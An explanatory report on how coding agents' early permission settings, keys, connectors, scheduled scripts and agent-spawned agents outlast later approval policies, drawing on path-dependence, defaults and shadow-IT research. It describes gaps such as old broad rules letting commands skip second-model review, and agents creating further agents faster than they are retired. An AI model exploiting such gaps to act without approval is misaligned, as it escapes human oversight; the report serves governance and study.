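David also argued that QWERTY was the wrong layout. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists retrained on a layout patented by August Dvorak, and reported that the gain in efficiency repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. *The Dvorak Keyboard* reports that the fourteen typists in the Navy's 1944 study needed an average of 52 hours of training to regain their old speed.

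In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reviewed the history and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* summarizes their objections to the Navy study, including that Dvorak apparently helped oversee it and that retraining on any layout makes typists faster. Dvorak's supporters accuse the two economists of leaving out relevant facts about the man who ran a later government test. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay (2013) concluded that QWERTY and its national variants were highly efficient adaptations to users' needs.

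A study of fourteen typists, run by someone with a stake in the result, is weak evidence that a whole industry chose wrongly. David's account of why the layout lasted does not depend on that claim. Typists and employers would have had the same reasons to stay with QWERTY if it had been the best layout available, so we cannot infer from its survival whether it was.

### When a lasting practice is an error

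In a later article, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. The examples in the table apply their definitions to agents.

| Degree | What it means | Example from agent use |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice still has effects, but nothing better was available | A team picked one of two equally good agents and wrote all its instructions for that one |
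| Second | The choice proved worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known at the time | A team gave its agent broad access before anyone knew of the attack that made this risky, and rebuilding would now cost more than it saves |
| Third | People knew of a better option that was worth its cost, and still did not take it | Every developer knows that the team would gain by changing modes, but each waits for the others |

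Only third-degree path dependence is an error that somebody could have corrected. A practice can therefore be path dependent and hard to leave without doing any harm.

The earlier example of 20 developers illustrates this. If they all work the same way, the shared practice is worth 20 to each developer who prefers it and 18 to each of the rest. If they split into two groups of ten, each following its own preference, every developer gets only 15. Even those who dislike the shared practice are therefore better off than they would be if the group split.

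Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that third-degree cases, in which the error is correctable, are common. In an example of Arthur's, the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and only 4 from technology B, although B becomes better for everyone once more than 30 people use it. Arthur expected people to choose A and stay with it. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that people can all choose B if they know the figures and expect enough others to join. If nobody knows the figures, the mistake is only second-degree. For the error to be third-degree, someone must know that B is better and still miss the chance to profit from arranging the switch, which they could do, for example, by owning B and paying people to adopt it early.

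Their main historical case is the home video recorder. Sony began selling its Betamax in 1975, and the rival VHS format reached American shops two years later with a longer recording time. Customers cared about that difference, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States despite Sony's head start.

This argument should apply to companies with some force. An employer pays for its developers' time and for the accidents their agents cause, so it has a reason to find the better practice, and it can make everyone switch on the same day. But it may not know how its developers supervise their agents, and the developers get most of the convenience of working without prompts while the company bears most of the risk. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) reported in an encyclopedia entry that claims of lock-in to inferior outcomes had no empirical support in private markets, but added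 that "in nonmarket contexts less is known." What happens inside a company is closer to a nonmarket context.

Their test also has a weakness, because Liebowitz and Margolis include the cost of organizing a change when they ask whether the change is worthwhile. A defender of an old practice can then always say that it survived because changing it would have cost too much. The test is informative only if somebody estimates those costs separately, without inferring them from the fact that nobody changed.

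Even with good estimates, whether a practice is inefficient may depend on whose costs count. Sydow and colleagues point out that any claim of inefficiency needs a base of reference, such as a group, a department or the whole organization. Working without prompts could be efficient for a software team and inefficient for the company that has to restore the files its agents delete. A new policy shows which view management has taken, but management can also be wrong about the costs.

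### How to tell lock-in from satisfaction

Researchers usually study path dependence through case histories, which Sydow and colleagues found to be the most common method in work citing their 2009 article. In 2010, the management scholars Jean-Philippe Vergne and Rodolphe Durand argued that case histories are a poor way to show path dependence and recommended simulations, experiments and counterfactual studies instead. Because a history happens only once, a researcher can establish that a team switched off its prompts in the first week and still works without them a year later, but not what the team would be doing if it had started differently.

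Case studies can also miss the self-reinforcing feedback that is supposed to distinguish path dependence from other kinds of persistence. Todea (2026) observes in *Organizational Path Dependence in the Light of Practices* that research on organizations often overlooks these mechanisms.

Agents make experiments easier, because a large company can start many similar teams at about the same time. It could randomly assign some teams to start with prompts on and the rest with prompts off, then let every team choose after six months. If nearly every team ends up without prompts, they probably all find prompts tiresome, and their starting point explains little. If the two groups remain different, the early setting mattered.

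A lasting difference could still be an imprint rather than path dependence. To show path dependence, an observer would have to measure at several dates how much leaving the practice disrupts work. The observer could ask a few teams to work with prompts for a week after one month, six months and a year of using agents, and record how much work they finish and how many scheduled jobs fail. Under path dependence, the disruption should grow with use, and grow faster in teams that use their agents more. If it is as large after a month as after a year, the teams face an ordinary switching cost.

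The comparison also has to be between whole teams. In Arthur's model, a newcomer adopts the leading practice regardless of their own preference. A developer hired into an old team after a policy change may therefore work exactly as the old members do. The test for persistence depends on whether a new team would have chosen the same practice, and this developer's behavior doesn't show that.

Finding out whether a team is satisfied with its current mode requires removing the obstacles to leaving it. The company could pay someone to convert the team's scripts, have everyone switch on the same day, and allow a month of practice before judging the results. Because training may improve people's work in either mode, other teams should get the same amount of help with their existing mode. After the month, the company could let each team choose freely. A team that was locked in will probably keep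 the new mode. If a team goes back to working without prompts, it probably prefers that mode, in which case making the switch easier will not get it to follow the policy.

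## How an agent's early settings outlive the decision behind them

An agent's stored settings can persist without anyone carrying them on, whereas imprinting and path dependence both require people to continue a practice. The settings are also stored in several places, and a new policy may change only some of them.

Suppose that in the software team's first week, a developer lets the coding agent query the customer database without asking for approval, because this helps it investigate bug reports. The human-approval policy introduced a year later covers these queries because they reach the network. By then, the developer's choice may exist in six places.

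| Place | Who writes it | Who inherits it | What a new policy changes automatically | How people forget it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | A developer, sometimes with the agent's help | Everyone who works on the same code | Nothing | Agents read it every day, people rarely do |
| Permission mode and rules | Each developer, or the team in a shared file | Later sessions, or the whole team | The mode, if administrators enforce one centrally | An allowed command no longer causes a prompt |
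| Access key | Whoever manages the database | Any program that can read the key | Nothing | It keeps working, and nobody knows what else uses it |
| Connector | A developer or the agent | Later sessions, or the whole team | Nothing, unless administrators control which connectors may run | People set it up once |
| Scheduled script | A developer or the agent | Whoever relies on its results | Nothing | It runs at night and attracts attention only when it fails |
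| Further agent | The first agent, or a script | Whatever that agent goes on to create | Only limits that cover the whole machine or account | Nobody chose its settings separately |

A written policy tells people what to do, but software reads these entries. Somebody has to find each one and change it.

### Instruction files

An instruction file is text that an agent reads when it starts work. In the example, it might contain an instruction to look up the customer's record before fixing a bug. Colleagues who download the code also get that instruction.

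Many teams rarely revisit these files. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, collected 3,387 of them from 1,000 public code repositories. Of the files whose history they analyzed, 40.4% had only one recorded modification. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, cite a study of 441 company repositories in which developers had never changed 73.8% of the AI configuration files after first saving them.

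A low number of edits is weak evidence of neglect, because many of the files are new. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026), 58% of 6,145 agent configuration files had been saved exactly once, but their median age was only four months, compared with 17 months for automated workflow files. Among files first saved in 2024 or later, the agent files still changed about half as often as the workflow files, at 0.4 times a month compared with 0.75.

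Editing an instruction file does not necessarily remove its outdated lines. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) traced three instructions that became wrong when developers moved the code they referred to. Developers later edited the three files 2, 4 and 13 times, and left the wrong line in place each time.

The researchers then had two AI models fix 22 bugs in 732 runs, with the wrong line left in, corrected or removed. When the wrong line stayed in, the agents used the outdated location in 78 of 80 runs if the line was a test command, and in 55 of 80 if it was a procedure for adding a component. They never used it in the 84 runs where the task didn't need it. They fixed the bug almost every time, so a manager looking only at results would not have noticed the problem. In the 133 runs that used an outdated location, 21 final reports mentioned the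 problem and none suggested correcting the line. No agent in any run edited an instruction file, though the task had not asked for that.

Agents may follow an old instruction even when they notice that it is out of date. Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one coding convention and the existing code used another. Two coding agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. One of them, Claude Code, pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Xu and Wu attribute this to training, in which models learn to rank tool output below instructions. The model receives the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. When Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's own instructions giving existing code precedence, the agents followed the code in 91.4% of choices.

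These experiments tested conflicts between instructions and code, not between instructions and company policy. A policy on the company's intranet doesn't reach the agent. If somebody copies it into the agent's instructions, it conflicts with the older instruction already there. The effect of the added sentence suggests that the policy should state that it overrides older instructions, but the experiments did not test this.

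A team may also have to correct the same line in several files, because different agents read different ones. Among the more popular repositories with instruction files, Shanto and colleagues found that 42.2% had files in more than one format. Of the 386 pairs of corresponding sections they compared, 16.1% gave different guidance. If the team deletes the database line from one file, a colleague's agent may still read it in another.

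Sometimes people hardly decided on a setting at all, for example when an agent drafted it. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) covers 4,738 repositories and records whether an AI helped create each instruction file. Researchers could use such data to test whether people revise agent-drafted lines less often than lines they wrote themselves.

### Permission rules that come back

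A permission rule can survive a new default but have no effect for months. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule by hand that let some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed any command that runs a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can do almost anything its user can.

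Auto mode ignores these broad rules, since they would let commands bypass the second model's review. But it doesn't delete them, and they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

This could defeat the policy in the example. If a developer once allowed all Python commands, switching from auto mode to manual mode to comply with the policy puts that rule back into effect. The agent can then query the database through a Python script with no prompt and no check by a second model, so the command gets less review than it did before the policy. To avoid this, administrators have to remove or override the old rules as well as set the mode.

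### Keys and connectors

An access key is a secret string that a program presents instead of a person's login. The database in the example accepts any program that has the key, not just the agent. The approval policy controls when the agent may run a command, but the key works until it expires or somebody revokes it. Administrators may hesitate to revoke a key if they don't know what else depends on it.

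The agent may reach the database through a connector. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. The protocol lets an agent use small programs, called servers, that offer tools such as a database search. According to Canale and Soulis, a server on the user's machine runs with the user's access rights.

Each agent product keeps its own list of servers, usually in the user's personal folder, so removing the database from one product's list leaves it in the others. Many developers use more than one product. In a vendor's survey of nearly 10,000 developer environments, which Canale and Soulis cite, 43% ran at least two AI coding tools. Many products also read a list stored with the code, so a whole team can inherit one person's connector.

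### Scripts and further agents

The developer might also have asked the agent to write a script that searches the database every night for records linked to new bug reports. Once scheduled, the script runs as an ordinary program with the stored key. The agent's permission mode has no effect on it, because no agent is running. Whether the policy covers the script depends on the policy's wording, since an agent wrote the script but does not issue its queries.

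If the script calls a language model and lets it choose what to do next, the script is itself an agent. Its author probably turned the prompts off so it could run at night. The script normally runs under the same account as the program that started it. Removing the original coding agent from the developer's laptop would not necessarily stop the script.

### When agent-made tools multiply

Canale and Soulis argue that tools made by agents could make unapproved technology grow much faster than before. Their starting point is a simple model of tools that employees adopt themselves:

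S(t+1) = (1 − δ) × S(t) + κ × A(t)

A is the number of employees who use unapproved tools, and each of them adds κ new ones a month. S is the number of unapproved tools in a given month, and δ is the share of them that people abandon or the organization retires each month. Once all N employees use unapproved tools, S levels off at κN/δ, where the number of tools added each month equals the number abandoned or retired.

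Agents change the model in two ways:

X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) × X(t) + ρ × A(t)

X is now the number of unapproved items, including scripts and connectors. People add them at a higher rate, ρ, because agents make building a tool almost effortless. A share φ of the items are agents or contain one, and each of these creates σ new items a month on its own. If σφ is greater than δ, agents create items faster than the organization retires them, and X grows exponentially.

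The retirement rate strongly affects how many items an organization accumulates. Suppose an organization has 100 items and, for now, its employees add no more. One item in five is an agent, and each agent makes a new item every two months, so agents add 10% a month. After a year, the organization has about 201 items if it retires 4% a month, or about 78 if it retires 12%.

With the lower retirement rate, only about 61 of the original 100 items still exist after a year, alongside about 140 new ones. If the agents copied the database key and permission settings into the new items they made, the first week's choice is now in about twice as many places. A search limited to tools that predate the policy would miss most of the copies.

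Retiring items faster than agents create them may still not reduce the total, because people keep adding their own. If employees add five items a month, the organization that retires 12% a month has about 132 items after a year and eventually 250. In Canale and Soulis's illustrative figures, raising retirement from 5% to 15% a month ends the exponential growth but leaves ten items per employee, ten times the level without agents.

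The model assumes constant rates and a steady share of agents among the items, and it leaves out limits such as computing budgets and employees' attention. If agents mostly produce ordinary scripts, the share of agents falls as the scripts accumulate, and growth slows even if people retire scripts no faster than before. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ and do not claim that any organization has passed the threshold. The model therefore shows what an organization would need to measure, but it cannot forecast how many items there will be.

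### Why experienced users turn prompts off

Users also change settings themselves. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the share of Claude Code sessions with full automatic approval rose from about 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with 750. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (continuous stretches of work), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

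One possible explanation is that people get used to the prompts, stop reading them, and then turn them off. Anthropic's later article on auto mode offers some support for this. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But the testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose, and a drop within one session is not the same as a change over months. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts with its own product.

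The rise in interruptions seems to count against habit, because people have to be watching to interrupt, but it may partly reflect a change of method. Users who don't get prompts have to interrupt the agent to stop an action they could otherwise have refused. The Decoder concluded that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Many interruptions also had little to do with risk: 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

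Another explanation is that experienced users have good reason to trust the agent. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Claude judged which tasks had succeeded. Even if it judged correctly, success at ordinary tasks is weak evidence about how often rare accidents happen. If an agent did something destructive in one session out of 1,000, nearly half of its users would reach 750 sessions without seeing it.

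The figures could also rise without anyone changing their behavior, if people who dislike prompts use the agent more. Suppose 20 of 100 new users approve everything automatically and the other 80 never do. If 15 of the 20 reach 750 sessions but only 20 of the 80 do, the share who approve automatically rises from 20% among new users to 43% (15 of 35) among experienced ones. This is a serious possibility because the experienced users used the agent unusually heavily. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the study on February 18, 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

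The published averages cannot separate these explanations. Anthropic could estimate the effect of selection by looking at the first 50 sessions of users who later reached 750. If those users already approved everything automatically in 40% of their early sessions, experience did little to change their approval habits.

The explanations have different consequences for a new policy. If the trust is justified, a new team would eventually work the same way, so the practice fails the test for persistence. If selection is the main cause, a policy requiring prompts would most affect the people who like them least, and the company should expect more resistance than a survey of new users would suggest.

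### What research on defaults adds

Part of the rise may come from the default setting at the time, under which Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user chose otherwise. Anthropic notes that some experienced users may simply have adjusted the product to their preferences as they got to know it.

The best-known research on how long people keep a default concerns pensions. In 2001, the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied what happened when a US company began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically. According to the summary in *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), employees were 50% more likely to participate. At least at first, most of those enrolled also kept the contribution rate and investment fund the company had chosen.

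Automatic enrollment at first applied only to new employees, for whom a US Treasury opinion approved it in 1998. A ruling in 2000 extended it to existing employees who had not joined. Applying a new rule or default only to new cases is called *grandfathering*. Anthropic did something similar when it switched to auto mode but left saved modes in place.

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results on defaults, covering 73,675 people. In yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who took it by an average of 27 percentage points. The effect varied widely, with 46 results clearly positive, ten showing no clear effect and two negative. Defaults worked better when people were likely to see them as a recommendation or as the status quo. How easy it was to stay with the default made no detectable difference, but few studies had varied that ease much.

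The analysis did not compare professional users with other people, so the 27 points are not a forecast for software developers. Many users of coding agents do change the default. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions were starting in the no-prompt mode by mid-2026, although manual approval was the default. 62% of users had used that mode at least once or had at some point told the agent not to ask again about a shell command.

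The difference may be that a pension default never interrupts anyone, while an approval default interrupts developers all day. If so, the pension research applies better to access keys, connectors and old permission rules, which don't interrupt anyone until something goes wrong. Developers would then tend to correct early settings that are too strict and leave those that are too loose.

The time available for a decision may also matter. White et al. (2021) point out in *The Limits of Defaults* how much the effect of defaults varies from study to study. In the paper's four experiments, a default gave an option a larger advantage when people had to decide quickly, and little or no advantage when they had longer. A developer who answers a prompt in the middle of a task is deciding quickly, while a team that sets aside an afternoon to review its settings has longer. But the people in these experiments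 all knew they had a choice to make, whereas a developer who has forgotten about the database key never makes a decision, however much time they have.

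## What happened to unapproved systems once they were found

Employees set up their own software at work long before AI agents existed. Researchers call a system *shadow IT* when neither the IT department nor senior management developed or approved it. Organizations eventually find some of these systems and have to decide what to do with them, so some evidence already exists of what happens to informal tools after they are found.

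In *Leaving the Shadow*, Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner (2020) reconstructed the histories of 27 hidden systems. They conducted 35 interviews, mainly in 2015 and 2016, with 29 people who had built, used or overseen the systems. The 17 organizations all had their headquarters in Germany or Switzerland and ranged from an IT services firm with 100 employees to corporations with more than 100,000. One system was an Excel sheet for calculating an airline's freight costs. Another was a file-sharing service that employees secretly ran in one of their company's data centers.

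The organizations replaced 11 systems and phased out four without replacing them. They kept the other 12, four under the IT department and eight under the business unit that had created them. The table shows how many systems in each group had each feature the researchers compared.

| Outcome | Systems | Both technical and social defects | Wide use | Important task | Strict IT policy | Trust between business unit and IT |
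|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phased out | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Replaced | 11 | 10 | 2 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| Kept, run by IT | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Kept, run by the business unit | 8 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

In their appendix, Fürstenau and colleagues list a forecasting tool for measurement equipment among the systems that business units kept, but they also write that a more advanced company system replaced it. If it was replaced, 11 systems survived rather than 12.

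### What separated the outcomes

Defects account for most of the difference between the systems that ended and those that survived. Technical defects included outdated software and poor connections to other systems. Social defects included dependence on a few people, unreliable suppliers and errors in the business logic. Of the 15 systems that ended, 14 had both technical and social defects. None of the surviving systems had both, although two had technical defects.

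A spreadsheet tool at a reinsurance company is typical of the systems that were discontinued. Employees used it to calculate damage ratios when they closed contracts. It performed poorly, its homemade connections to the data warehouse caused problems, and it depended heavily on the knowledge of outside consultants. The business unit had turned to consultants because it doubted that the IT department could meet its needs, and the company's IT policies did not prevent this. The company replaced the tool when it migrated to another version of Excel. It still needed the calculation, but the tool was small enough to replace easily.

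The link between a system's faults and what happened to it may look stronger than it is. For most systems, the researchers had only one informant, who already knew the outcome. People who helped shut down a system have a reason to remember its faults, while people who still run one have a reason to play them down. Faults also make hidden systems more likely to be found, because a business unit may need the IT department's help when something breaks. A system that works well may stay hidden for years and never appear in such a study.

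The phased-out systems differed from the replaced ones in the importance of their tasks. The researchers classed the work of all four phased-out systems as unimportant to the organization and the work of the other 23 as important. This is partly circular, since deciding not to replace a system is itself a sign that nobody thought its task important. At a recycling company, for example, a system for routing trucks failed after its software supplier went bankrupt, and the company put off replacing it until it had introduced a new company-wide business system.

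Six of the eight widely used systems survived, compared with six of the 19 with fewer users. Systems that many departments use tend to have more connections to other systems and routines, which makes them harder to replace. The two widely used systems that did not survive fit this explanation. The secret file-sharing service was technically simple, so its many users could be moved to a central service. The other was a customer database at the IT services firm, where employees made the change easier for themselves by building Excel sheets to supplement the new system.

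An earlier paper, *Why Do Shadow Systems Fail?* (Fürstenau, Sandner and Anapliotis, 2016), reached a similar conclusion. It drew on interviews with 31 experts about 26 systems and found that small systems were more likely to disappear, particularly if they were not critical to the organization. Several problems often occurred together when a system ended. The two samples probably overlap, so this is not independent confirmation.

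Strict IT policies seem to have affected who ran a surviving system more than whether it survived. Four of the ten systems under strict policies survived, all run by the IT department. Under relaxed policies, eight of 17 survived, all run by their business units.

The business unit and the IT department trusted each other in only four cases, and all four systems ended. In the 23 cases without trust, 11 systems ended and 12 survived. One of the four systems was a planning database that an employee of an IT services company had built without authorization. Its unreliable data had contributed to serious planning failures. The company replaced it but involved its creator in introducing the new system, so the creator was willing to share what they knew. Four cases are too few to show that trust makes people give up their own systems, but they suggest that it can make replacement easier.

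### Why 12 out of 27 is not a rate of persistence

The researchers' 44% survival rate after discovery applies to systems, not to informal practices, which can outlast the systems they began with. At the IT services firm, the old customer database went out of use, but employees were still building their own spreadsheets to do what the official system didn't.

A system can also survive while the practice around it changes. *A multiple case study on the nature and management of shadow information technology* (Zimmermann, Rentrop and Felden, 2017) examined three companies that had detected hidden systems. In 62% of cases, the companies decided to reengineer the system or move some of the related work to the IT department. A count of surviving systems would not show whether a company had thoroughly rebuilt a system or left it alone.

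The sample is another reason not to read the figure as a probability. Fürstenau and colleagues asked about cases that the interviewees considered critical or revealing, and could include only systems that people were willing to discuss. If an IT department deleted a dozen minor spreadsheets without argument, probably nobody thought them worth discussing. The researchers also did not follow the systems over time, so they would not have known whether a business unit lost a "surviving" system a year later or rebuilt one that the company had shut down.

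Even a representative sample would cover a slightly different situation, because these organizations were discovering systems rather than introducing a rule. They often found hidden systems during a reorganization or a large IT project, and they then decided about one system at a time, usually under existing policies. A new policy on agents would apply to many teams at once, including teams whose agents were already known. It might also give them a deadline and a reason to compare their practices. Fürstenau and colleagues suggest future research on policies that organizations issue after finding a hidden system, which would be closer to the situation with agents.

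### When the organization approves what it finds

Organizations that kept an unapproved system usually made it official. A marketing unit at a bank, for example, had bought its own software for customer data although the bank had a central system. The software worked as intended, served the whole unit and had several connections to other systems. After it was discovered, the IT department wanted more control over it, but the unit was unwilling to explain its requirements and blocked the change. The bank added the software to its official list of applications, and the unit went on developing it with an outside consultant.

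In *Business-managed IT*, Kopper, Fuerstenau and colleagues (2018) describe legitimization as a common enough outcome to need its own name. They use "business-managed IT" for systems that a business unit runs openly, including formerly hidden ones that the organization has found and legitimized. The unit may manage such a system exactly as before, but the new status can still matter because the relevant managers now know about the system and can monitor it and apply existing controls. If they don't do so, official status doesn't change how people work.

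An early practice can therefore persist by being officially adopted, though not every case meets this report's test. At the bank, a new marketing unit might well have had to use the central system, which would mean the old unit kept its software only because it already had it. But the bank's purchasing rules were relaxed and may never have prohibited the software, so it is unclear whether any control should have changed the practice.

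The test has a different result for a disaster simulation at a reinsurance company, which the business unit kept because the IT department lacked the knowledge and resources to maintain it. A new unit with the same needs would probably have made the same choice, so the simulation's survival shows little about the influence of its informal beginning.

An organization can also approve a tool but take control of it away from the people who introduced it. At a savings bank, three business units used modified standard software that automatically delivered market data. The bank discovered it during a reorganization and decided to keep it because it worked well and many people relied on it. But the bank's policy was to bring scattered systems back under central control, so the IT department took it over from the units.

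*From Shadow IT to Business-managed IT and Back Again* (Klotz, Westner and Strahringer, 2020) uses four cases to argue that responsibility for a system can change over its lifetime. An organization that approves a system may therefore need to check later whether the people and terms it approved have changed.

### Why new hidden systems replace old ones

Shutting down a hidden system does not remove people's reason for building it. *Shadow Systems, Risk, and Shifting Power Relations in Organizations* (Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner, 2017) studies this problem at a mid-sized savings bank, possibly the one with the market data system. It describes two feedback cycles that move power back and forth between business units and the central IT department.

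One cycle begins when a unit's needs change and its relationship with the IT department is distant. Going through the department then costs too much or takes too long, so the unit sets up its own system and depends less on the department. An earlier conference version of the study, *Shadow IT, Risk, and Shifting Power Relations in Organizations* (Furstenau, Rothe and colleagues, 2016), adds that the IT department lacked knowledge of the business.

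The other cycle works in the opposite direction: when people come to see hidden systems as a risk, the bank shuts some down and centralizes control of others, which returns power to the IT department. If the department is still distant and the units' needs keep changing, the units again feel pressure to build new systems. The researchers concluded that formal risk-management programs may not stop this if they leave the causes in place.

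Hidden systems may turn up at such a bank every few years because of current conditions, rather than because an early habit survived every attempt to control it. If any unit in the same position would have built one, the systems fail the test for persistence. Similarly, if developers wait weeks for access to an approved agent, some will probably set up their own, whether or not they worked informally before.

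This evidence comes from a single bank, whose cycles may not be typical, but it suggests that an organization should check not only whether hidden tools exist but when their use began. If most of the tools it finds are older than its policy, the problem may be that old tools are staying in use. If most are newer, it should look first at what its approved tools and procedures lack.

### What these cases predict for agents

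If agents follow the same pattern, those that many people use for important work will be the most likely to stay in use after they are found, often with official approval. Suppose the software team's company finds the script that searches the customer database every night. The company will probably drop or replace the script if only its author reads the results and it fails whenever the database changes. It is more likely to register the script and keep it running if developers, support staff and managers all depend on the results.

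This prediction is about usefulness and entanglement, neither of which makes a system safe. Fürstenau and colleagues did not separately record how much data each system could reach or what damage it could do. They found that under strict policies, systems that could not easily gain features such as a secure login became candidates for replacement. Under relaxed policies, a company might approve a popular agent mainly because removing it would disrupt too much work, and might leave its original access key and permission rules unchanged.

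The prediction probably applies better to the scripts and connectors employees build around an agent than to the agent itself. A commercial coding agent has a vendor that maintains it, so it is less likely to have the defects that ended many of the older systems. The scripts and connectors are more like the reinsurance company's spreadsheet, because they may depend on one person and may stop working when something else changes.

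Agents could also make organizations less likely to abandon unapproved systems because of defects. When the employee who built a spreadsheet left, the remaining employees often couldn't repair it. A current coding agent can read, document and fix an unfamiliar script, so an organization might keep tools that it would once have had to abandon. But the IT department can also use an agent to build an approved replacement quickly. Which effect is larger may depend on whether business units start repairing their scripts before IT departments start replacing them.

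## Personal phones at work: devices came under management, messaging habits less so

Organizations usually decided case by case what to do about hidden systems, but they set general policies for employees' personal phones. Many now set general policies for agents too, so phones are a closer comparison in that respect.

Before 2007, people who read work e-mail on a phone often used a BlackBerry that their employer had bought and managed. Apple began selling the iPhone that year, and the first Android phone followed in 2008. Employees bought these phones themselves and wanted to use them for work, which became known as *bring your own device* (BYOD). At first, employers had few ways to control a phone they didn't own. In 2010, Apple and Google both added features that let a company enforce settings on an employee's phone and erase it if it went missing.

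Two years later, the Digital Services Advisory Group and Federal CIO Council published *Bring Your Own Device* (2012), a toolkit for US federal agencies that wanted to let staff work on personal devices. InformationWeek's *Feds Give Agencies More BYOD Advice* described it as a step toward meeting federal workers' demands. The toolkit did not require any agency to allow personal devices, and an accompanying post, *Enabling a Mobile Workforce through Bring Your Own Device*, said that BYOD was still in its infancy and might not suit every agency.

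The working group behind the toolkit had studied programs that federal and state agencies already ran, and the toolkit included examples of existing policies. Agencies that started early therefore influenced the advice that later ones received. But those programs were official, so the toolkit is not an example of informal habits becoming rules.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first published guidance on mobile phones in 2008. *Guidelines for Managing and Securing Mobile Devices in the Enterprise (Draft)* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2012) proposed a revision, which NIST completed in June 2013. According to Route Fifty's *Mobile security guide* (2013), the new version was partly a response to the move toward "bring your own device" (BYOD) and covered both personal and employer-issued devices. A further revision, *Guidelines for Managing the Security of Mobile Devices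 in the Enterprise* (Howell, Franklin and colleagues, 2023), replaced it and sets out five steps for managing phones, from working out what the organization needs to disposing of old devices.

### What employers could control on a phone

An employee enrolls a phone by registering it with the company's server and letting that server enforce certain settings. Employers can make enrollment hard to avoid by refusing to deliver company e-mail to phones that aren't enrolled. The main controls differ in how much they depend on what the employee does after enrolling.

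| Control | What it does | What still depends on the employee |
|---|---|---|
| Enrollment | Lets the company check and enforce settings on the phone | Whether to use the phone for work at all |
| Encryption | Makes stored data unreadable to someone who cannot unlock the phone | Keeping the passcode secret |
| Remote wipe | Erases the company's data, or everything on the phone | Reporting a lost phone quickly |
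| Separate work area | Keeps company data apart from personal data | Choosing where to hold a conversation |

The 2012 toolkit offered agencies three ways to handle work data on a personal phone. They could keep the data on their own computers and let the phone access it remotely, or store the data in a secure application on the phone. The third and loosest option, which Government Technology quotes, let work and personal data mix as long as the phone met minimum security requirements.

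All three options allowed employees to keep using personal phones. They changed how employees set up their phones but let them choose which phone to use. Continued use of personal phones under such a policy therefore does not count as persistence, because the policy was never meant to end it.

The separate work area protects both the company's data and the employee's privacy, because the employer normally cannot read the personal side. This compromise mattered later because the company has no record of business discussed in a personal messaging app, even if the phone is enrolled and encrypted and meets every technical requirement.

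### Business messages on personal apps

Guidance documents show only what employers could do. Some of the best evidence of how employees behaved comes from US financial firms, which must keep records of many of their business communications. Regulators use the term *off-channel communications* for business messages sent outside a firm's approved channels. A typical example is a banker discussing a deal with a client on WhatsApp.

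The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of derivatives markets, penalized firms for failing to keep such messages. The first settlement, with J.P. Morgan Securities for $200 million, came on December 17, 2021, according to the law firm Steptoe. On September 27, 2022, the two agencies announced penalties totaling about $1.8 billion.

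The SEC brought 95 actions and imposed $2.3 billion in penalties from its 2022 fiscal year onward, according to its own enforcement review (SEC, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Releases Its Enforcement Results for FY 2024* (2024) puts the CFTC's penalties since December 2021 at over $1.23 billion, on 28 institutions. The two agencies' penalties total about $3.5 billion.

In the September 2022 cases, SEC staff had the firms collect messages from the personal devices of a sample of bankers and traders. The SEC (2022) reported that employees at all 16 firms routinely discussed business in messaging apps on their personal devices from January 2018 through September 2021, and that the firms failed to keep most of the messages. Those involved included supervisors and senior executives.

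The firms' own rules usually prohibited the use of unapproved messaging apps. In two cases that the CFTC (2024) announced in March 2024, employees of US Bank and Oppenheimer had broken internal policies by using such apps, including some of the supervisors responsible for enforcing those policies. Global Relay's *CFTC fines two firms for firm-wide use of unapproved comms* reports that every employee whose device the investigation sampled had violated the firm's policy.

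The better-supported finding is that the habit was widespread within the penalized firms, including among people whose job was to prevent it. The evidence does not show how common it was in finance as a whole. Investigators may have sampled the employees most likely to have broken the rules, and a firm whose staff used only approved channels would not be among those penalized. Global Relay also sells compliance services to firms with this problem.

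The reason people used these apps is less clear. One obvious reason is convenience, since clients and colleagues already had them. But Goldsmith Romero (2022), in *Statement of Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero Regarding Holding Wall Street Accountable*, said that bank staff used encrypted apps and private e-mail to avoid creating records and evade oversight. The remedy depends on the reason, because a recorded app that is just as easy to use should win over people who wanted convenience but not people who wanted to leave no record.

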